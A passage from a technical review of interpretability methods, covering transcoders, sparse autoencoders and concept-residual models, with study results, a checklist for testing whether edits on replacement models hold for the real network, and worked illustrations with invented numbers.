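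A later study isolates the transcoder's part in this. An MLP has thousands of inputs and outputs, so its slopes form a matrix, the Jacobian, which records how much each output changes for a tiny change in each input. As long as the error stays constant, the copy responds to a tiny edit according to the transcoder's Jacobian, while the real network responds according to the MLP's. In the three-layer example, the transcoder's slope is 0.8 and the MLP's is 1.

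Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the two matrices for Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model. Nearly all of the agreement came from what they call neuron features, which are transcoder features that closely copy a single neuron of the original MLP. Those features alone gave about 0.3, and all the others together gave about 0.05. In later layers, keeping the MLP's most active neurons and zeroing the rest matched the slopes at least as well as the transcoder did.

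The 0.3 and the earlier 0.8 measure different things. The Jacobian covers only the MLP and counts every input direction equally, including directions that ordinary text may hardly use. Ameisen and colleagues compared activations after specific changes, and the residual stream may have carried part of each change forward unaltered in both models. The two studies also used different networks and dictionaries. The Jacobian describes only very small edits, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the same mismatch appears under the large edits used for steering.

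They built a replacement model from the most active neurons plus a trained linear correction. It reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than the transcoders did, but its next-token predictions were closer to the original model's. This suggests that more accurate reconstruction doesn't always make a replacement model behave more like the original. Some of what a transcoder learns to reduce its reconstruction error seems to have little effect on what the model does.

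In a case study of addition in Llama-3.1-8B, the neuron features were also the only ones with a strong effect when ablated. Removing their contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. So some features in a transcoder can still be informative even when the transcoder shows a mismatch on average.

### No error, but the wrong steps

A copy can respond wrongly to an intervention even if its errors are zero. Suppose the MLP at layer 1 reads x and outputs x, and the MLP at layer 2 reads that output and outputs the same value. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both outputs with a single feature that reads x at layer 1 and writes x to both layers. Its errors are zero for every x. But if an analyst sets the output of layer 1 to zero, layer 2 of the real network also outputs zero, while the copy's layer 2 still outputs x.

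Georg Lange, a co-author of a February 2026 post on this problem, argues that training encourages it because the sparsity penalty favours solutions that miss features in the middle layers. The penalty is lower for one active feature than for two, so the transcoder can reduce it by skipping the intermediate step. Lange treats faithfulness as a stronger requirement than giving the right output on unfamiliar inputs, since two different circuits could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly.

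Someone who only wants to predict outputs may not care which circuit the copy uses, but the choice matters to an analyst who edits an intermediate step, because the two circuits then produce different outputs.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible real case, in which the model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". With one transcoder per layer, the graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merges them all into features at layer 1, which makes the graph much easier to read and removes the risk that one missing feature breaks the chain. But the longer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another. If the real network works that way, the shorter graph is unfaithful because it doesn't show this interaction.

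Shabalin and Piotrowski found an indirect sign of the same problem in two open cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature used its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original network, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They call this result preliminary, and it doesn't show how editing those features would affect the model.

### Tracing features in image models

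Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, avoid following each attention and MLP component separately. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer of an image classifier, and connect the features and error terms of each layer to those of the next. An image has hundreds of patches, so they average each feature over all of them. They estimate the importance of the edge from u to d as

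(slope of the class score with respect to d) × (slope of d with respect to u) × (u − u₀),

where u₀ is the median value of u across the dataset. They then keep the most important nodes at each layer as a circuit.

Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the researchers correct them before using them. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, their full method raised the faithfulness of the circuits for a standard vision transformer from 64.9% to 94.1%. Faithfulness, as in Marks and colleagues' work, is the share of the model's score that remains when only the circuit is left intact.

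They also checked the connections inside the circuit by ablating its nodes at one layer and measuring how far the activations of its later nodes fell. The average fall was 54.5%, compared with 46.9% for the basic method and 35.6% for randomly chosen features. So a circuit that accounts for nearly all of the output can contain later features that keep almost half their activation when its nodes at an earlier layer are ablated. The test confirms that the earlier nodes affect the later ones, but it doesn't compare each fall with the one predicted from the edges, so it can't detect a mistake like the one in the three-layer example.

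*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the local replacement model to FLUX.1, which generates images from text by removing noise over several steps. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step. The replacement model freezes the same parts as in language models, along with the set of active features, so its response is exactly linear. Ablating a feature inside it would only repeat the sums that produced the graph, so testing the graph requires intervening in the original generator.

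There they scale a feature up or down and look at the finished picture. The edited MLP's output comes from its transcoder, which appears to drop the error at that layer. The other layers run normally, so their errors can change. In one experiment, people judged whether edits changed the colour that the generator tends to give an object, without knowing which edit they were seeing. Editing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than editing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than editing the same number of features chosen because they were active together.

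The graphs were evidently useful for choosing what to edit. Mazur and colleagues looked through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs for examples, and kept a graph if it suggested something they could test, whether or not the test later succeeded. This avoids the most obvious kind of selection bias. But a finished picture is a coarse measurement, like those in the language-model case studies, because an edit can produce the right colour even if the graph gets the size of every effect wrong.

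### Edits with several dictionaries at once

An analyst may also want to use dictionaries at several layers in the same run, and the combined effect is usually not the sum of the separate ones. *ReSAE* measures the difference. Let Δ_S be the rise in a language model's loss when reconstructions replace the activations at every layer in the set S, and let Δ_ℓ be the rise when only layer ℓ changes. The overinteraction is

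OI(S) = Δ_S − Σ_{ℓ in S} Δ_ℓ.

Suppose the dictionaries at layers 6 and 12 both miss the same detail, and removing it at either layer alone raises the loss by 0.3. The separate increases sum to 0.6. But once the replacement at layer 6 has removed the detail, the replacement at layer 12 may remove nothing more, so the two together also raise the loss by 0.3. The overinteraction is then 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. It can also be positive. If later layers can compensate for either replacement alone but not for both, the loss rises much more under joint replacement than the small separate increases would predict.

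In Pythia-1.4B, with ordinary dictionaries at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, the overinteraction was strongly negative, especially when few features were active. The residual stream carries much of the same information from layer to layer, so separately trained dictionaries learn it repeatedly. The *ReSAE* dictionaries encode only what the previous chosen layer doesn't predict, and their decoder directions overlapped less. With at least 80 active features per token, their overinteraction was much closer to zero.

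These dictionaries explained 78% to 86% of the variance in the original activations, compared with 82% to 90% for the ordinary ones, but the language model usually performed better with them. When every dictionary encoded activations from an unedited run, these dictionaries preserved the model's predictions better than the ordinary ones at every setting. With 320 active features, they gave a loss of 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the untouched model.

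The result was less clear when each dictionary encoded activations that earlier replacements had changed. Ordinary dictionaries did better when very few features were active, and the new ones did better when 160 or 320 were. Encoding changed activations is closer to what happens in a multi-layer edit, so a dictionary that works well on clean activations can still be a poor choice for a combined edit.

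Cross-layer transcoders don't remove this difficulty. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced the MLPs of an image model with either cross-layer or ordinary transcoders. Replacing them only in late layers, such as 7 to 11, kept performance close to the original, but replacing them in every layer and for every image patch lowered it with both kinds of transcoder.

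Comparisons between ablations that span several layers also need to account for how many features each one removes. *ReSAE* distinguishes removing the n most relevant features across all the dictionaries from removing the n most relevant in each one. With four layers, the second edit removes four times as many features. If it has a larger effect, the cause could be that the concept is spread across layers or that the edit removes more features.

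## Checking whether a conclusion holds for the real model

A single edited run rarely supports a claim about the real model, but repeating the edit under other conditions usually takes little extra work. The eight checks below are in the order someone would need them.

1. Name the target. Decide whether the claim is about inserting an edited vector, about the original network behind a copy, or about an input where the concept is really different. Also decide which output to measure and how big a difference would matter. This step produces no evidence, but the same held-fixed run can be exact for a claim about insertion and wrong for a claim about a changed input.

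2. Make the same edit twice, once with the unexplained term fixed and once with it changed. If the outputs agree on every input, the choice doesn't matter for those inputs. Both versions can still be wrong together, for instance if neither removes a second copy of the wing colour.

3. Give each edited run a matched baseline, meaning an unedited run that treats the unexplained term in the same way. Add a random edit of the same size and, if the model samples its answers, a repeat of the unedited run. These runs separate the effect of the concept from the effect of disturbing the model. They can't show that a feature has the right label.

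4. Read the edited state again with the encoder or a separate probe. The right reading shows that the edit reached the model, which rules out a bug in the editing code. A reading of zero doesn't show that the concept has gone.

5. Measure how far the unexplained term moved, compared with how much it varies between ordinary inputs. A large move is a reason to distrust the held-fixed result. A small one is reassuring only if later layers are insensitive to it. In a hybrid concept model, this check needs a changed photograph.

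6. Replace the residual with one from another input and keep the concepts. This shows how much the answer depends on the residual. But it also creates pairs that the model may never have met, so some of the damage may come from their strangeness.

7. Test subsets of the edits as well as the full set. Verghese and colleagues found that correcting every concept can help even when stopping partway does harm. In a language model, two features that carry the same information may each seem useless until someone ablates both. A sample of subsets can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, since 20 features have over a million subsets.

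8. If the claim comes from a copy, repeat the edit in the unmodified network and compare the activations at several depths. Agreement just after the edit doesn't guarantee agreement further on. A hybrid concept model is usually the deployed model itself, so it has no separate original to compare.

### Putting in a random residual

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, made residual replacement one of three tests for hybrid models:

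- A positive concept intervention replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones.
- A random concept intervention replaces them with the concepts predicted for another, randomly chosen input.
- Random residual injection keeps the concepts and puts in an arbitrary residual.

If the concepts are complete, a model that uses them should be accurate with true concepts, fall to about chance with random ones, and lose little accuracy with a random residual. If the concepts are incomplete, a random residual should lower accuracy even in a model that uses them properly, because it removes information that the concepts lack.

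The benchmark has two complete concept sets, the knee X-rays and the birds with attributes shared across each species. It also has two incomplete ones. In the first, a model sorts photographs into 100 classes, but the concepts identify only which of 20 broader groups a photograph belongs to. Each group contains five classes, so identifying the group perfectly gives only 20% accuracy. The second uses the birds with the original, noisier attribute labels for each photograph.

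The table compares a plain bottleneck, an ordinary hybrid, and a hybrid whose training penalises the estimated mutual information between the concepts and the residual. Each figure is the average accuracy over three training runs.

| Data and model | No edit | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, shared attributes: plain | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Ordinary hybrid | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
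| Penalised hybrid | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |
| Knee X-rays: plain | 69% | 96% | 39% | – |
| Ordinary hybrid | 72% | 78% | 67% | 46% |
| Penalised hybrid | 67% | 94% | 40% | 66% |
| 100 classes, 20 groups: plain | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| Ordinary hybrid | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| Penalised hybrid | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| Birds, separate attributes: plain | 47% | 37% | 2% | – |
| Ordinary hybrid | 76% | 77% | 74% | 2% |
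| Penalised hybrid | 73% | 75% | 54% | 5% |

On the birds with shared attributes, the ordinary hybrid's answer usually followed the residual when the residual and the concepts disagreed. Substituting another photograph's concepts lowered accuracy only from 79% to 75%, while a random residual lowered it to 4%. True concepts raised accuracy to 93%, which could suggest that the model relies on its concepts, but they presumably helped where the residual left the species in doubt.

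Zabounidis and colleagues therefore argue that positive interventions are not enough. Another of their hybrids, which decorrelates its activations instead of using the penalty, also reached 96% on these birds with true concepts. But with random concepts it still scored 60%, compared with 19% for the penalised hybrid, so testing with true concepts alone would not have revealed the difference between them.

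In the 100-class results, where the concepts are incomplete, both hybrids should lose most of their accuracy under random residual injection, and they do. The penalised hybrid falls to 11%, the accuracy the plain bottleneck gets from the predicted group alone. The ordinary hybrid falls to 2%, so it apparently makes little use of the group even when the residual is useless.

When each photograph had its own attributes, the ordinary hybrid made almost no use of the concepts. Setting the concepts to their true values even made the plain bottleneck worse, possibly because the encoder's scores average out some of the annotators' mistakes in those values. Relying little on noisy concepts may be sensible, but the concepts then explain little of what the model does.

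These hybrids learned to predict the label from the true concepts and the residual. Their loss was the same as L_int, which Espinosa Zarlenga later added to ordinary training, but here it replaced the ordinary label loss. So a model can train on fully corrected concepts and respond well to corrections, yet the residual can still override them.

The researchers also asked whether estimated mutual information could replace the interventions. When the residual had eight or more numbers, the estimate accounted for between 31% and 88% of the variation in accuracy after correction, depending on the dataset and the residual's size. This relationship is too loose for the estimate to replace the interventions.

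### Tests of the residual since 2023

The closest later test is Debot and Marra's score for dependence on the residual, described earlier. For models with a vector residual, they usually replace each residual with the average one, or with a learned constant if training used their penalty. The score then doesn't depend on a random draw, but the average may be a vector that no photograph produces.

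Their most useful addition is a task whose concepts are complete, so the residual is unnecessary. The task is to sum two handwritten digits, and the concepts are the digits. Models trained only for accuracy still relied heavily on the residual, even when the label predictor was a neural network that could have learned to sum the digits. With the penalty, models with a neural network predictor became accurate without the residual. Models with a linear label predictor could be accurate or independent of the residual, but not both, for the same reason as in the XOR example.

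The 2023 remedy, separating the residual from the concepts, is neither sufficient nor necessary to make a model rely on the concepts. It is not sufficient because the residual can still carry other information about the label, and it is not necessary because f may not use the residual, even if it copies every concept. In one design, the residual determines which logical rule the model applies to the concepts. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the task and the residual has no information about them, the choice of rule would have to be random.

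Estimating the score precisely also requires a fairly large test set. For 1,000 inputs, Debot and Marra's formula puts the true score within about 4.3 percentage points of the measured one with 95% confidence. Their worked example gives 2 points, but that margin would require about 4,600 inputs.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* measures how much the concepts contribute to the answer. A value near zero means that the model does not use them, so correcting them will have no effect. In one test, a model trained with the residual switched off 10% of the time stopped relying mainly on its concepts once about 40% of them were missing.

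### Feature scores and actual effects

Researchers often choose which features to edit in a language model by how well the features' activations track a behaviour. Guo and colleagues tested this selection method on four models and eleven tasks, including capital cities and simple arithmetic. They chose features using 7,063 prompts and measured the effects of editing them on 1,755 others. They kept the error term in every edit, so their results apply to the insertion question.

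As described earlier, they compared predictions from a straight-line fit to observed activations with predictions from the network's gradient. The gradient prediction is

α(Δ) = E[Δ · ∇F],

where Δ is the edit, ∇F is the slope of the output with respect to the activation, and E is the average over prompts.

A prediction from a fit can differ from the gradient prediction. Suppose an activation has two numbers that are always equal, and the output copies the second. A fit on the first number predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1. But editing only the first number doesn't change the output, and the gradient prediction is zero.

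In the four models, the gradient prediction was typically only 3–5% as large as the fit's prediction. For small steering edits, the gradient prediction was closer than the fit's to the measured effect in all 380 cases. It nearly always gave the right direction, even when the edit was as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, most measured effects differed from the prediction by more than half, so learning the size of the effect requires running the edit.

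The gradient also helped to choose features. In 28 comparisons of candidate features, it ranked the one with the largest steering effect first 16 times. The statistical score used to select the candidates did so three times, and the straight-line fit did so once.

### A perfect match that never fires

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) starts with a small artificial network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 features into 8 numbers and represents 22 of the features well. Bal trained dictionaries of 128 features on those numbers and matched each true feature to the closest dictionary direction, counting it as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90, ignoring sign. Bal then presented each true feature by itself and checked whether the matching dictionary feature became active.

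In a good dictionary, 2 of the 22 matches never fired, although both were almost perfect geometrically. In a deliberately poor dictionary, 17 of 22 never fired. The abstract reports this as 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold, but the detailed account identifies only one of the 17 as having passed.

When Bal retrained both dictionaries with stricter control of the software, the good one again had 2 silent matches out of 22. In the poor one, 18 features passed the threshold, and 3 of those were silent. The poor dictionary's original count of 17 out of 22 is therefore an unreliable guide to how common the problem is, even in this toy setting.

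Some dictionary features perfectly match the direction of a network feature but never fire for it, because the match ignores sign. Suppose the network stores feature A as +1 along some direction and feature B as −1 along the same direction. A dictionary feature pointing towards A also matches B, apart from the sign. But its encoder sets negative values to zero, so it fires for A and never for B.

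Ablating that dictionary feature on an input containing B does nothing, because its activation is already zero. But pushing the activation backwards along the feature's direction produces B. In one such case, the push changed the intended output 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. Someone monitoring the feature would therefore miss B completely, even though they could switch B on by steering with it.

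Bal drops the reconstruction error in both the edited and unedited runs and compares outputs computed from reconstructions. Ablating a feature that doesn't fire has no effect with or without the error, because there is nothing to subtract. For features that do fire, the effects are measured in a network running on reconstructions.

Bal also tried a published dictionary for GPT-2, using 83 concepts and a looser threshold of 0.50. Seven concepts passed, and one of their matches never fired. With so few cases, the true share of matches that never fire could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 51%. One dictionary feature was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Counting how often a feature fires when its concept is present takes one run of the encoder and should be done before any ablation.

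### A medical test of both families

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a concept-bottleneck language model and a sparse autoencoder on detecting hazards in 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. They wanted each model to catch hazards it had missed without losing those it had already caught.

Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, detected 65 hazards, but a simple probe of its internal activations distinguished hazards from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its behavior.

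That gap is probably overstated. The researchers detected warnings by searching for keywords, and a better search raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%. The way the messages were collected also made the probe's task easier. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless messages, and the rest came from real patients. A probe that recognised only the source of a message would score about 0.83. Even at the first layer tested, where the network had done little processing, the probe scored 0.96. A probe can also succeed by detecting information that later layers don't use.

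The concept model was Steerling-8B, which combines features of both families. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how this design splits the network's final vector h:

h = k + u + ε,

where k comes from labelled concepts, u from unlabelled concepts that the model discovered, and ε is whatever remains. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* page puts the numbers at about 33,000 labelled concepts and 100,000 discovered ones. The split is exact because ε is defined as h − k − u, just as a dictionary's error is defined by subtraction.

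The effect of an edit therefore depends on how ε is treated. If an edit changed k to k′ and the model then recomputed ε from the old h, the sum would be k′ + u + (h − k′ − u) = h, and the edit would have no effect. Basu and colleagues overwrote the labelled concepts but did not report what happened to ε. Many answers changed, so the model can't have recomputed ε this way.

For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 of 28, set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average value in detected cases, and rebuilt the activation with the decoder. They don't mention adding the reconstruction error back, so they appear to have dropped it.

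They also tried adding a vector that points from the average missed hazard to the average detected one. This keeps everything else in the activation. The main results were:

| Edit | Misses corrected | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to high values from detected cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
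| Qwen, hazard features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, random features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random vector at strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling edits changed many answers, but editing random concepts changed about as many. The edits may have done little more than make the model answer again. Before any edit, Steerling caught 36% of hazards in these physician-written cases. If every new answer were an independent draw with that chance of success, we would expect 36% of misses to become detections and 64% of detections to become misses. With the random edit, the rates were 31% and 62%. The baseline runs sampled their answers, and the paper specifies deterministic decoding only for the experiments that added vectors to Qwen. Repeating the unedited Steerling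 run with another random seed would have shown how many answers change without an edit.

The autoencoder's result is odd in the opposite way, because editing the hazard features changed no answers, and neither did editing random ones. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. That is possible, and 20 features are few when about 1,455 are active on each token. But replacing a whole activation with an imperfect reconstruction would normally change at least some answers. An edit that never reached the network would also change none. The paper doesn't report reading the edited activation again, which would distinguish these explanations, or running the model on an unedited reconstruction, which would show what dropping the error does.

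The strong vector did best, though it left 76% of misses uncorrected. Its random control at strength 10 did not finish within the computing budget. The comparison also counts only hazards, so a model that called every message an emergency would get a perfect score. False alarms among the 256 harmless messages therefore matter too.

These results don't establish which family works better, because the models, the missed cases and the edits all differed. Steerling's concepts sit after the last transformer layer, so no later layer could have undone the edit. Basu and colleagues' explanation is that the labelled concepts contributed little, since 99.92% of their activations were below 0.01. If so, the decision depended mostly on the discovered concepts and ε, much as a bird classifier's decision can depend mostly on a residual channel.

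Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, reports that adding and removing Steerling's concepts directly controls what the model writes. This need not conflict with the medical result, because making a text mention a topic is a different task from correcting a judgement about a patient. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

### What common patterns suggest

Most patterns have more than one explanation. For example, *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) interprets worse predictions after a true correction as a sign that the correction destroyed leaked information. In a hybrid model, the same pattern can arise when the correction changes what an untouched residual means.

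| Observed pattern | Likely reading | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and changed versions agree | The choice doesn't affect this result on these inputs | Look for a copy of the concept that both versions leave in place |
| Fixed and changed versions disagree | Part of the effect passes through the unexplained term | Use the version that fits the target, and report both |
| Correction has no effect | The model ignores the concept, the residual holds a copy, or the edit failed | Read the state again, then replace the residual |
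| True value makes the prediction worse | The edit erased useful leakage or changed what the residual means | Correct other subsets, or change the residual too |
| True concepts help but random ones barely hurt | The residual usually decides the answer | Put in another input's residual |
| Effect appears only when the error is dropped | The baseline is mismatched, or the error holds a backup of the information | Compare with an unedited reconstruction and probe the error |
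| Random edits do as much | The effect isn't specific to the concept | Repeat the unedited run |
| Ablation does nothing but steering works | The feature was inactive, or other features replace it | Count how often it fires, then ablate groups |
| The copy matches the network only in nearby layers | The traced path supports only a short-range claim | Measure the later effect in the original network |

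### Illustration: correcting a bird's wing

The numbers in this example and the next are invented. The cormorant detector from earlier outputs 0.4c + 0.6z and has a threshold of 0.75. For the photograph in which glare has washed out the wing, correcting c to 1 while holding z at 0.3 gives 0.58, so the detector still rejects the photograph. The birdwatcher wants to know what the model would output for the same bird in a clear photograph.

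She retouches the photograph to remove the glare. The encoder now gives c = 0.95 and z = 0.85. With c corrected to 1, the output is 0.91 and the model predicts "cormorant".

The residual moved by 0.55, which accounts for all of the 0.33 difference between the two outputs. As a control, she makes a similar edit to a patch of sky. This leaves z at 0.31, so retouching by itself doesn't seem to raise z.

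Next she keeps c at 1 and tries residuals from other photographs. A gull's residual of 0.1 gives an output of 0.46, and another cormorant's residual of 0.9 gives 0.94. So the corrected wing is not enough by itself, but it is necessary if z never exceeds 1, because the output can't exceed 0.6 when c = 0.

She can report that the model would probably recognise this bird without the glare, and that correcting the wing score alone would not make it do so. She has tested only one bird and one concept, so she can't say how often other corrections would fail.

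### Illustration: removing a plural feature

An analyst wants to know whether a language model needs a "plural subject" feature at layer 10 to choose "have" over "has". She measures the model's preference for "have" as the log-probability of "have" minus that of "has", averaged over prompts with plural subjects.

| Run | Preference for "have" | Change from matched baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited network | 3.0 | – |
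| Feature removed, error kept | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Random active feature removed, error kept | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| Unedited reconstruction, error dropped | 2.2 | – |
| Feature removed, error dropped | 0.4 | −1.8 |

In the real network, removing this feature has barely more effect than removing a random one. If she had run only the tests in the last two rows, she would have concluded that the model depends heavily on this feature.

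She encodes the edited activation again and the feature is zero, so the edit worked. But a probe trained on original activations still detects a plural subject in 96% of the prompts. When she also removes the probe's direction, keeping the rest of the error, the preference falls to 0.5. Removing a random direction of the same size instead leaves it at 2.7.

The network apparently does use information about grammatical number at layer 10, but the dictionary feature holds only part of it, and the error holds enough to replace that part. To be more certain, she could remove groups of related features and check prompts with singular subjects.

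She had also traced the original ablation through a local replacement model. One layer later, the predicted change had a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the real one and was about the right size. Eight layers later, the similarity was 0.4 and the predicted change was three times too large. She can use the trace to describe what the feature affects at layer 11, but she would need to make separate edits in the original network to check the traced path from there to "have".
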